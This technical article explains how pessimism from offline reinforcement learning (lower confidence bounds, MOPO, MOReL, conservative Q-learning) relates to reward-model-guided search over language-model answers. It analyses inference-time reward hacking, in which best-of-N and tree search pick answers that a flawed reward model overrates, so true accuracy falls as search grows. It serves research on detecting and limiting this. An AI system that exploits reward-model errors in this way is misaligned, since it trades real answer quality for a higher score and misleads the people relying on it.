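# Pessimism from offline reinforcement learning in reward-guided language model search

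## Searching for good answers with a reward model

Pessimism is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. It comes from offline reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from a fixed set of past data and cannot try anything new. The program judges each option by a cautious estimate of its value, and lowers that estimate further when it has little data about the option. Researchers have recently applied the idea to language models that generate many candidate answers and use a separate learned model, the reward model, to pick one. This search improves answers up to a point. But the reward model makes mistakes, and searching through more candidates makes it more likely that the search will find one the reward model overrates.

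### Sampling answers and scoring them

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(logit / T), where T is the temperature, a sampling setting. At T = 1, a token whose logit is one point above another's is 2.7 times as likely, and at T = 0.5 it is 7.4 times as likely. A sampling program draws a token at random from these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model and its sampling settings together define a distribution over complete answers. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that changing the settings changes the distribution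 that a search draws on. The language model whose samples a search uses is called the base model, or reference policy.

Sampling repeatedly helps because it can turn up good answers that the model rarely produces. If a base model solves a problem one time in twenty, 64 independent samples contain at least one correct solution about 96% of the time. The remaining task is to identify it. A program can check some answers, such as code that comes with tests, but most requests have no such check when the model answers, so a reward model stands in for one.

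A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Its training data are comparisons: people, or other AI models in their place, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, links the marks to the scores:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

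A gap of one point means a 73% chance that the judge prefers A, and a gap of two points means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives high probability to the choices the judges made, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that only differences between scores matter here. Adding ten to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4.5 means nothing by itself. Lambert also notes that the chosen answer need not be correct, because the judge only has to prefer it to the alternative shown, and sometimes both are wrong.

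Some reward models score unfinished answers. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. A value function estimates how much reward the finished answer will earn, given the text so far. A partial solution can score well on the first and poorly on the second, because its steps may all be correct without making progress toward an answer.

### From best-of-N to tree search

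The simplest search, best-of-N, draws N answers from the base model, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each query, often use related techniques. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves the choice unchanged. This is not true of a pessimistic rule that subtracts a penalty from each score, because the penalty has to suit the scale of the scores.

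Reward-guided decoding uses scores while the text is being generated, whereas best-of-N scores only complete answers. Ideally, one would sample each answer y to a prompt x with probability proportional to π(y | x) · exp(λ · r(x, y)), where π is the base model's probability, r is the reward, and a larger λ gives the reward more influence. But drawing even one token exactly from this distribution requires a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length, as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Practical methods replace the sum with an estimate from a learned value function, which predicts how well each candidate token or step will turn out, and favour candidates with high predictions.

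Beam search keeps several partial answers at a time. Ordinary beam search ranks them by the base model's probability, while reward-guided beam search ranks them by a reward or value model. In the version described in *AIRL-S* (2025), a paper on search with process reward models, the program samples N first steps, scores them, keeps the best N/M, and samples M next steps from each to get back to N. With N = 16 and M = 4, it keeps four partial answers each round. Best-of-N is the special case with only one round, as *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) notes of earlier best-of-N experiments.

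Monte Carlo tree search divides its effort less evenly. It grows a tree of partial answers by repeating a cycle. Starting from the prompt, it walks down the tree, taking at each fork the branch with the highest value of

μ + α · √(ln(visits to the parent) / visits to the branch),

where μ is the branch's estimated value and α a constant (1.25 by default in *AIRL-S*). At the end of the walk it adds new steps, writes each of them out to a finished answer, scores the result and passes the score back up the tree. The second term of the formula is large for branches with few visits. Tree search is thus optimistic about what it has not yet explored, which is the reverse of pessimism. The optimism does little harm where another visit can correct a bad estimate. It cannot correct an error in the reward model, however, since every further visit goes to the same reward model for its score.

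All these methods except best-of-N need a value for a partial answer. Hariri and colleagues define this value as the average quality of the completed answers when a given model continues from that point. A half-written proof may have a high value if a strong model continues it and almost none if a weak one does. The model that predicts what comes next is called the rollout model, and for plain text it is usually the base model. Search is also used beyond plain text. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes methods that score function calls and the intermediate actions of agents. To look ahead from an action, a search may have to predict a tool's output or a user's reply, and the rollout model can get that prediction wrong even when the reward model is perfect.

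A bad score also does more damage when the program searches over partial answers. An unfairly low score removes one candidate in best-of-N, but in beam search it can remove every candidate that would have continued from the same partial answer. If the program discards every partial answer that leads to a correct solution, continuing the search can't recover one.

### True reward and reward hacking

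The true reward is the quality the user cares about, such as whether a proof is correct or whether a person would prefer the answer. The search has no access to it, so it uses the reward model's score instead. In some searches, increasing a parameter, such as N in best-of-N, raises the expected score and moves the output further from what the base model would normally write. Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking as the case where, past some value of that parameter, the true reward falls while the score keeps rising.

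*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, gives a real example. The prompt concerns Schrödinger's cat. A one-sentence answer that correctly names quantum superposition scored 4.48. Wrongly replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" lowered the score only to 4.47. A third answer, which repeated the error and added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. Best-of-three would return this third answer, because best-of-N takes the top score however small the margin. If these were Bradley-Terry scores, its lead of 0.18 over the correct answer would mean only a 54% chance that a judge prefers it.

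Length is one of several features that can raise a score without raising quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. *RM-Bench* includes a "hard accuracy" measure of how often the right answer outscores a wrong one written in a more favoured style. For instance, the wrong answer may be detailed, with headings and bold type, while the right one is short and plain. Guessing would give 50%. In *BiasReducer* (2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues tested five reward models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on such pairs. The models averaged 52.5%, ranging from 44.6% to 60.0%. Editing their final layer raised the average to only 60.8%.

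Some reward models favour longer answers and others favour shorter ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares five reward models on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. DeBERTa, an older model, picked the correct answer 83.7% of the time when that answer was the wordy one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. The other four did better when the correct answer was the concise one, in one case by 81.2% to 56.2%. A blanket penalty on length would presumably have made those four worse, so remedying reward hacking requires finding out where a particular reward model is unreliable.

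With enough candidates, errors like these can reduce accuracy. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ran plain best-of-N with a small Llama model and the OASST reward model. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

### The analogy with offline reinforcement learning

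In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action in some state and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state according to its dynamics. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total reward. Normally it learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning it has only a log of what some other policy did, so it optimises against estimates that it cannot check. Best-of-N similarly relies on reward estimates that it cannot check. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) presents its account of the method as a variant of offline alignment, the training of language models on a fixed set of preference data.

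| Offline reinforcement learning | Language model search |
|---|---|
| Fixed dataset of past behaviour | Comparisons that trained the reward model |
| Policy that collected the data | Base model |
| Learned reward or value estimate | Reward model |
| Learned dynamics | Rollout model |
| Policy optimisation | Search over candidate answers |

The match between offline reinforcement learning and search is imperfect, and some of the differences affect which methods carry over. Offline reinforcement learning produces a policy for every state the agent may encounter, whereas search produces one answer to one prompt, so Huang and colleagues measure its shortfall prompt by prompt. Working on a single prompt is easier in one respect, because the program can sample the base model as often as its compute budget allows and get the exact probability of each answer. In offline reinforcement learning, the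 policy behind the data is often unknown. But a reward model that is accurate on average may be badly wrong on the prompt being answered.

The dynamics of text are also usually trivial, because appending a token to a string gives a longer string and there is nothing to learn. Lambert describes the standard set-up for training on human feedback as having no state transitions. The prompt is the state, the complete answer is the single action, and the episode ends there. Best-of-N has the same one-step form. The row for learned dynamics is therefore empty unless a search has to estimate how a partial answer will turn out, or how a user or a tool will respond.

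The loosest row pairs the data-collecting policy with the base model. In the offline problem, that policy produced the dataset by definition, but the answers in a reward model's comparisons may come from quite different language models. Lambert reports that comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, but also that many teams use an off-the-shelf reward model. Yu and colleagues did so too, and they date OASST to 2023 and their Llama base model to 2024, so the comparisons can hardly have included that model's answers. They use samples from the base model as a practical stand-in for the reward model's training data, which may work well but is an assumption. An answer can be typical of the base model and still be out of distribution for the reward model, meaning unlike anything in its training data. A rule that keeps the choice close to the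 base model does not protect against this.

### Two tests for a pessimistic rule

Two tests apply to any pessimistic rule. The equal-budget test is whether the rule gives a higher true reward than plain best-of-N at the same budget. The no-decline test is whether it prevents the true reward from falling as the budget grows. A rule can pass one test and fail the other. Picking a candidate at random never gets worse as N grows, but it never improves on a single draw either. Another rule may beat best-of-N at every N and still get worse from some point on.

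Yu and colleagues report the peak accuracy over all N, the final accuracy at the largest N, and the drop between them, which are the figures both tests need. Comparing only final accuracies makes a new method look too good, because plain best-of-N has already collapsed by the largest N. Beating the peak of best-of-N is harder. But to stop at that peak, a user would need to know the right N in advance, which takes examples with known true reward, so a method that matches the peak without such tuning is still an improvement. Huang and colleagues give a theoretical counterpart to the no-decline test, calling an algorithm "scaling-monotonic" if it is guaranteed not to over-optimise the reward model beyond a certain point, however large N becomes. In an experiment, the no-decline test is informative only if plain best-of-N declines within the range of N tested.

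Comparing search methods at "the same budget" also requires care about what the budget counts. An ensemble of five reward models scores every candidate five times, and a tree search uses computation on branches it later abandons. Hariri and colleagues ask that comparisons count generation, scoring and control together. They also distinguish two kinds of experiment. When competing rules choose from the same bank of finished candidates, any difference comes from the rule. Running each rule from start to finish instead shows whether the whole procedure was worth the computation it used.

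Experimenters also need a way to measure true reward. On maths problems, they can use the share of correct answers. For open-ended requests, Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue for the win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons in which a judge prefers the method's answer to another model's. They prove that earlier approaches, designed for expected true reward, are suboptimal on win rate, so a rule's result on the equal-budget test can depend on whether the experimenter measures expected true reward or win rate.

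## Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

### Why rarely tried actions look good

Suppose a log of past decisions covers two actions. One averaged a reward of 0.6 over 1,000 trials, and the other averaged 0.9 over 4 trials. A program that chooses the action with the higher average picks the second, although a mediocre action can easily average 0.9 over so few trials. If the program first subtracts from each average a penalty of one over the square root of the number of trials, the first action drops to 0.57 and the second to 0.40, so it picks the first.

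The problem gets worse as the number of rarely tried actions grows. Suppose 20 actions are all worth 0, each reward has random noise with standard deviation 1, and the log contains 4 trials of each action. Each action's average is an unbiased estimate, but the highest of the 20 averages will typically be around 0.9. The program picks the action with the highest estimate, which is often high because of error. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this a "spurious correlation", since the same data determine both the choice and the error. If the program could still act, it would try the chosen action again and the average would fall, but an offline program can't collect new data.

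When decisions come in sequences, the error spreads. Many methods learn a function Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. They train it towards the target r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where r is the logged reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Training one estimate on another is called bootstrapping. As Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a comes from the log but a′ comes from the policy, which is trained to favour actions with a high Q. If the log never shows a′ in state s′, there is no data to correct Q(s′, a′). The update copies its error into Q(s, a), and later updates carry it to earlier states.

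### The lower confidence bound

The remedy in the two-action example is a lower confidence bound: choose the action with the highest value of

estimate(a) − Γ(a),

where Γ(a) is a penalty that reflects how uncertain the estimate is.

This rule limits the regret, meaning the shortfall in true value from the best action, if Γ(a) is at least as large as the error of the estimate for every action. The cautious estimate of an action then never exceeds its true value, and for the best action it is at most 2Γ(best) below the true value. Since the program picks the action with the highest cautious estimate, its regret is at most 2Γ(best). In the example, this limit is 0.06 if the well-tried action is better and 1.0 if the rare action is better. A limit of 1.0 is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound does not depend on the penalties on the other actions, so a log can contain any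 number of bad actions with little data without loosening it.

Jin and colleagues prove the same for sequences. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the value of every action, subtracts Γ, clips the result to the possible range, picks the best action and passes its value to the step before. If Γ bounds the estimation error at all states, actions and steps together with probability at least 1 − ξ, then with that probability

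regret ≤ 2 · Σ E[Γ(s, a)],

where the sum runs over the steps and the expectation follows the path of the optimal policy. What matters is how well the data cover the good policy's own path. They also prove that, for problems with a linear structure, no algorithm can improve on this by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps. Their penalty is the exploration bonus of online algorithms, like the one in tree search, with its sign flipped.

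The review *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives a sharper version of the bound. Each state-action pair's contribution is proportional to how often the optimal policy visits it, multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcome and divided by the square root of how often the data-collecting policy visits it. Reducing a pair's logged visits to a quarter doubles its contribution.

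The condition on Γ is hard to meet even in simple cases. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, guarantees only a 73% chance that the penalty 1/√n covers the error for a given action. By the same inequality, covering 1,000 actions at once with 95% confidence takes a penalty of about 2.3/√n. The penalty must therefore grow with the number of options a program chooses among, though only slowly.

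### Penalties and halts in simulated experience

Counting trials works for a few actions, but a robot almost never visits the same joint angles twice, so practical methods need another measure of uncertainty. Model-based methods learn a model of the dynamics from the logged data, then train the policy on experience simulated with that model. Without a safeguard, the policy learns to exploit the model's mistakes.

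In the method of Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, the program trains several neural networks on the log, each of which predicts the next state and reward along with a spread around the prediction. It then starts from logged states, lets the policy act in the learned model for a few steps, and replaces each reward by

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u estimates the error of the dynamics model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the rest.

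The guarantee again requires u to be at least as large as the true model error everywhere. In that case, no policy can earn more in the penalised simulation than it would in reality, and the learned policy π̂ satisfies

η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λ · ε(π) for every policy π,

where η is the true return and ε(π) is the discounted total of u along π's simulated path. One can take π to be the policy that collected the data. The model should be accurate where that policy went, so the learned policy should not be much worse. The theoretical value of λ is severe, however. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, it comes to 99, and a model error of 0.01 is then enough to cancel almost the largest possible reward. In practice Yu, Thomas and colleagues set λ by hand and use for u the largest spread that any network predicts. They acknowledge that this measure has no guarantee.

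MOPO was tested on D4RL, a benchmark of fixed datasets drawn largely from simulated running tasks. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. MOPO's average score was higher with the penalty than without it on 11 of 12 datasets, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The exception was a dataset for Hopper, a one-legged body, that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour. On that dataset, MOPO scored 23.7 with the penalty and 56.0 without it, while a policy that simply imitated the data scored 111.9. Even with the penalty, MOPO could learn behaviour that the data did not contain. Trained on logs of a simulated cheetah running, it learned to make the cheetah jump while running, with a return of 4,017 compared with 1,809 for the best episode in the logs.

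*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard boundary instead of a graded penalty. A detector marks a state-action pair as known if it can guarantee that the learned dynamics there are within a tolerance of the true dynamics, and as unknown otherwise. When a simulated episode reaches an unknown pair, it moves permanently to an artificial state called HALT and receives a reward of −κ at every later step. The policy therefore learns to avoid unknown pairs.

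Their theorem bounds how far a policy's value in this altered simulation can be from its true value. It can exceed the true value only by terms that shrink as the data grow. How far it can fall below depends mainly on a factor γ^T, where T is the step at which the policy first meets an unknown pair. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.90 if this happens at step 10 and under 0.01 if it happens at step 500. A good policy is therefore severely undervalued if it leaves the data early, but only slightly if it leaves late. The soft penalty in MOPO is less severe in principle, because a policy can take a few risky actions and return to familiar states.

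The halting mechanism is still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops simulated episodes in unreliable regions and shows that this amounts to planning in a MOReL-style model, except that the reward after stopping is zero instead of negative. This is pessimistic only if continuing would normally earn more than zero.

### Conservative values without a simulator

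Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, needs neither a dynamics model nor an explicit measure of uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues add one term to the usual training of Q. The program minimises

α · (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the logged actions) + ½ · (squared distance from the bootstrapped target).

The new term pushes Q down for actions the policy favours and up for actions in the log. Where the two coincide, the pushes cancel. Setting the derivative to zero shows the size of the effect in one update:

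Q(s, a) = target − α · (π(a | s) / π_data(a | s) − 1).

Suppose the logged decisions took action A 90% of the time and B 10%, and the new policy does the reverse. The value of B falls by 8α and that of A rises by 0.89α. The average value over the new policy's choices falls by 7.1α. This average drop is the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the two policies, as *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. A penalty of the same form also appears in methods that keep a language model's choice close to the base model.

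The value of A went up, so CQL does not give a lower bound for every action. Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy's average estimated value is a lower bound on its true value if α is large enough, and that the required α shrinks as the amount of data grows. They regard the weaker bound as an advantage, because a bound on every action would underestimate values more than necessary.

Unlike a count-based penalty, CQL's penalty depends on the ratio of probabilities and not on the number of samples. If B makes up 10% of a log with a million entries, its value is known precisely, and a penalty of 1/√n would be negligible. CQL still lowers B's value by 8α, and more data wouldn't shrink that penalty unless someone also reduced α. This may explain why CQL did worse in the experiments in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* as the share of random behaviour rose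 in a mixture of random and expert data. The expert's actions become a smaller part of the log, so a policy that prefers them receives a larger penalty.

### Caution about the dynamics instead of the reward

MOPO and MOReL both lower the reward when the next state is uncertain. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022) argue in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* that this penalty can be unwarranted. Several plausible models may predict different landing positions for a robot's foot, but all predict that the robot will recover equally well from each position. The uncertainty is then harmless, but the reward penalty still applies.

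This method leaves the reward unchanged and biases the simulation. At each step, the program draws N candidate dynamics models from its current distribution over models, estimates the policy's value from the next state each one predicts, and continues from the k-th worst of those states. If three candidates predict states with values of 49, 50 and 51, the worst is only 1 point below the average, but if the values are 10, 50 and 90, it is 40 points below. A larger N makes the estimate more pessimistic, a larger k makes it less so, and N = k = 1 gives ordinary sampling without pessimism.

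Guo and colleagues prove that this procedure is equivalent to planning with a reweighted belief about the dynamics. The weights peak at the (k − 1)/(N − 1) quantile of outcomes, so with N = 10 and k = 2 the plan concentrates on dynamics at about the 11th percentile, whereas classical robust planning considers only the worst case. On D4RL, the method clearly beat the previous best on 9 of 18 datasets and was competitive on the others, without separate tuning for each task. It relies on the belief including dynamics close to the true ones, because resampling cannot produce an outcome that every candidate rules out.

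### Whether the uncertainty measures track real errors

The theorems need a penalty that bounds the dynamics model's error, but the practical methods use a heuristic instead. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) measured how well six such heuristics follow the true error. In one test, they trained models on a D4RL dataset and evaluated them on data from other policies. In a harder test, they trained policies without any penalty, kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their model-generated steps in the real simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between each heuristic and the true error, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no correlation.

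| Uncertainty measure | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Largest disagreement between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
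| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The plain standard deviation of the ensemble did best or tied for best in every column. On HalfCheetah, two measures from published methods were close to useless, and the good measures became less reliable for exploiting policies, which are the ones a penalty has to catch. Even a correlation of 0.8 is much weaker than the bound in the theorems, because a measure can rank most errors correctly and still miss a few large ones that an optimiser will exploit.

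Lu and colleagues also found that the successful measures tracked the model's error more closely than they tracked distance from the logged data. Some inputs far from that data received low uncertainty. A penalty should be small for such inputs if the model generalises well to them, but this means low uncertainty is not evidence that an input resembles the logged data.

An ensemble may not be necessary. In *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) ran MOPO with a single model that predicts each part of the next state in turn, given the parts already predicted. It outperformed ensembles on D4RL, which they attribute to better calibration, meaning that its predicted spread more closely matches its errors.

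### A different explanation for the successes

If the penalties work by guarding against model errors, a perfect model should need no penalty. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned dynamics with the true simulator. This reduced the uncertainty, and therefore the penalties, to zero, and performance collapsed on most of the datasets for Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. On the medium-quality data, the score fell from 106.6 to 17.2 for Hopper and from 87.7 to 7.2 for Walker2d, but only from 74.6 to 72.2 for HalfCheetah.

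They attribute the failure to the short length of simulated episodes. Model-based methods start from a logged state and simulate only k steps, to keep errors from accumulating. Some states are reachable at step k but never earlier. The program uses their values in the training targets for step k − 1, but never simulates an action from them, so it never trains those values. The values can be far too high, and the policy then favors actions that lead to those states. In a toy problem with exact dynamics, correcting the values of 0.4% of the states fixed the failure. On D4RL, model errors could explain the exploding values only if the rewards sampled from the learned model had been around 100 million, but they stayed below 10.

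On this account, MOPO and similar methods succeed partly by accident, because dynamics uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where the untrained states also lie. Sims and colleagues instead train several Q-functions and use the lowest of their values in the target. With the true dynamics and the same medium-quality data, this scored 101.6 on Hopper and 101.2 on Walker2d. The experiment therefore supports pessimism about values rather than dynamics. It doesn't show that dynamics errors are harmless in general, because the learned models are highly accurate on these benchmarks. Sims and colleagues describe dynamics error as a separate problem that may need its own penalty elsewhere.

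Real robots are a harder test of the dynamics model. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a model with five prediction heads on logs from ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and penalised the variance between the heads as in MOPO. This variance and the actual prediction error both rose as the model predicted further ahead. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in simulation but failed on the real dynamics, where the robot collided with things or could not walk. With λ at 2.0 or above, the policy became too cautious. A value in between worked, and they report successfully deploying on hardware a walking policy learned entirely from logged data, to their knowledge the first from a model-based method. Rewards in simulation were highest for the settings that failed, so they could not have been used to choose λ.

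### Doing without conservatism

A pessimistic agent avoids unfamiliar actions that would turn out badly, but it also misses those that would turn out well. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot-machine arms. The logged data contains only pulls of one arm, which pays 0.5 on average. An agent with a large uncertainty penalty pulls that arm forever, even if the other pays far more. The paper's Bayesian agent instead maximises average return over an ensemble of plausible models, so it tries the unknown arm briefly and keeps whichever turns out better. It loses slightly if the unknown arm is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

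To extend this to robot benchmarks, they simulate 64 to 512 steps, where earlier methods simulated only a few. A target built from H simulated steps gives the bootstrapped value at the end a weight of γ^H. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256, so an inflated value distorts the target much less in a long simulation. This is consistent with the diagnosis of Sims and colleagues. Across 33 datasets, their algorithm, NEUBAY, performed about as well as leading conservative methods and set the best result yet on seven. It did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage. It still relies on a measure of uncertainty, because it stops a simulation early when the ensemble's predictions differ too much.

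Part of NEUBAY's advantage depends on feedback after deployment. The agent can try an unknown arm, observe the reward and return to a known arm if the result is poor. Best-of-N returns one answer and never observes its true reward, so it gains nothing from a trial that goes badly. Averaging over plausible models is still a reasonable alternative to pessimism for a single choice. In the opening example, adding two imaginary trials averaging 0.5 to each action, as a mild prior, gives the rare action an estimate of 0.77 and leaves the common one at 0.60. The rare action therefore has the higher expected reward if that prior is sound. A pessimistic rule selects the common action because doing so limits the loss without relying on a prior.

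### Conditions for a transfer to language models

The penalty has to target the estimate that is uncertain. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the theory behind MOPO and MOReL takes the reward as known and the dynamics as uncertain. In best-of-N, the reward is uncertain and there are no dynamics to learn, so MOPO's u would be zero for every answer, however badly the reward model overrated it. The one-step lower confidence bound applies more directly, with Γ bounding the reward model's error. Dynamics penalties matter again when a search has to simulate a user or a tool. If a search stops at partial answers and relies on a learned value function, the edge-of-reach problem is a reason to check whether training covered any partial answers of that kind.

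Γ also has to hold for the answers the search selects. A measure that works on typical answers may fail on the one selected from thousands, much as the correlations on HalfCheetah dropped for exploiting policies. Experimenters should therefore check the measure on high-scoring candidates at large N.

Errors that more data would not remove are harder to handle. Jin and colleagues assume that the logged rewards come from the real problem, so the remaining error is due to limited data. Human comparisons may violate this assumption. If judges consistently prefer longer answers regardless of quality, a reward model trained on a million of their comparisons will overrate long answers with high confidence, and an ensemble trained on the same comparisons will probably give similar scores. A penalty on epistemic uncertainty cannot detect this error because the estimated uncertainty is low.

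Coverage requires that the base model produce good answers often enough for the search to find them, and that the reward model's training comparisons include similar answers. If the comparisons lack similar answers, the penalty will lower the scores of good answers, and an excellent but unusual proof could lose to a mediocre but familiar one.

Finally, the penalty needs a strength, λ. Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so a fixed low reward like the one in MOReL's HALT state is meaningful only relative to the range of scores for the prompt. The robot experiments suggest that setting λ too high or too low can remove the benefit of pessimism. Finding a good λ takes examples with known true reward, as does finding the best N, so a fair comparison lets plain best-of-N use the same examples to choose N.

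## How selection exploits errors in the reward model

### From score ranks to expected reward

As N grows, the results of best-of-N depend less on how well the reward model ranks typical answers and more on which answers it scores highest.

For a given prompt, let an answer's quantile u be the share of the base model's answers that score lower. If ties are negligible, the quantiles of random samples follow a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, whatever the scale of the scores. A candidate at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 candidates all fall below it, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N candidates can be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density N · u^(N−1). If Q(u) is the average true reward of answers at quantile u, the expected true reward of best-of-N is

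V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du.

At N = 1 the density is flat, and V(1) is the average quality of a single sample. At N = 64 the winner comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time. The formula also holds when V and Q are averaged over many prompts. Khalaf and colleagues used it to derive HedgeTune, a method for choosing how strongly to select.

Suppose that answers below the 90th percentile are correct 40% of the time and those between the 90th and 99th percentiles 80% of the time. In the top 1%, only 10% are correct, because some kind of wrong answer gets extremely high scores. The winner lies below the 90th percentile with probability 0.9^N and below the 99th with probability 0.99^N, so

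V(N) = 0.4 · 0.9^N + 0.8 · (0.99^N − 0.9^N) + 0.1 · (1 − 0.99^N) = 0.1 + 0.7 · 0.99^N − 0.4 · 0.9^N.

| N | 1 | 5 | 19 | 32 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 43% | 53% | 62% | 59% | 36% | 10% |

From N = 74 onwards, best-of-N does worse than a single random sample. If the highest-scoring 1% of answers had been as accurate as the band just below them, best-of-N's accuracy would have climbed towards 80% instead. That change would raise the average accuracy of all the base model's answers only from 43.3% to 44%, so a test of the reward model that averages over all answers could easily miss the defect.

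Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?*, a study of when best-of-N declines, that the same reasoning gives the value of one more candidate. A new candidate changes the result only if it outscores all the earlier ones. For any quantile u, the N earlier candidates all lie below u with probability u^N, and the new one lies above it with probability 1 − u. A rise or fall in Q at quantile u therefore raises or lowers V by its size times u^N · (1 − u). In the example, Q rises by 0.4 at the 90th percentile and falls by 0.7 at the 99th. The 20th candidate adds 0.0054 to V through the rise and subtracts 0.0058 through the fall, so V peaks at N = 19.

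So V never falls if Q never falls, and V has a single peak if Q rises and then falls. In the second case, a user can stop at the first N where another candidate brings no gain. But measurements up to some N can't rule out a decline at larger N. A defect confined to the top 0.01% of scores changes accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points at N = 32, but may dominate the result at N = 100,000.

### Which kinds of error cause a decline

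An answer with a very high score may be good, with a large positive error in its score, or bad, with an even larger error. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0, and the score is the true reward plus a random error. A score of s then requires an error of s − 1 if the answer is good and s if it is bad. The odds that the answer is good are p(s − 1) / p(s), where p is the probability density of the error.

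| Distribution of the error | Chance that the answer is good at score 3 | At score 10 | At score 100 | Best-of-N as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | Keeps improving |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | Levels off |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 60% | 51% | Improves, then returns to the level of a random sample |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones | 45% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | Ends below a random sample |

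The density of a Gaussian falls off faster and faster, so the explanation that needs the larger error becomes less and less plausible as the score rises. A Laplace distribution has exponential tails, so each extra point of error is less likely by the same factor, and a score of 100 is no better evidence than a score of 3. The Student-t distribution has heavy tails, which shrink more slowly than any exponential. An error of 100 is then almost as likely as an error of 99, so an extreme score is almost no evidence about the answer. In the last row, the highest scores come from bad answers only because their scores vary more.

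Gui and colleagues prove that the first three patterns hold whenever the true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it. In the Student-t case of the table, the best N is 11. With Gaussian errors, performance keeps improving, but further gains can require many samples. With good and bad answers as above, the remaining shortfall shrinks more slowly than any power of N.

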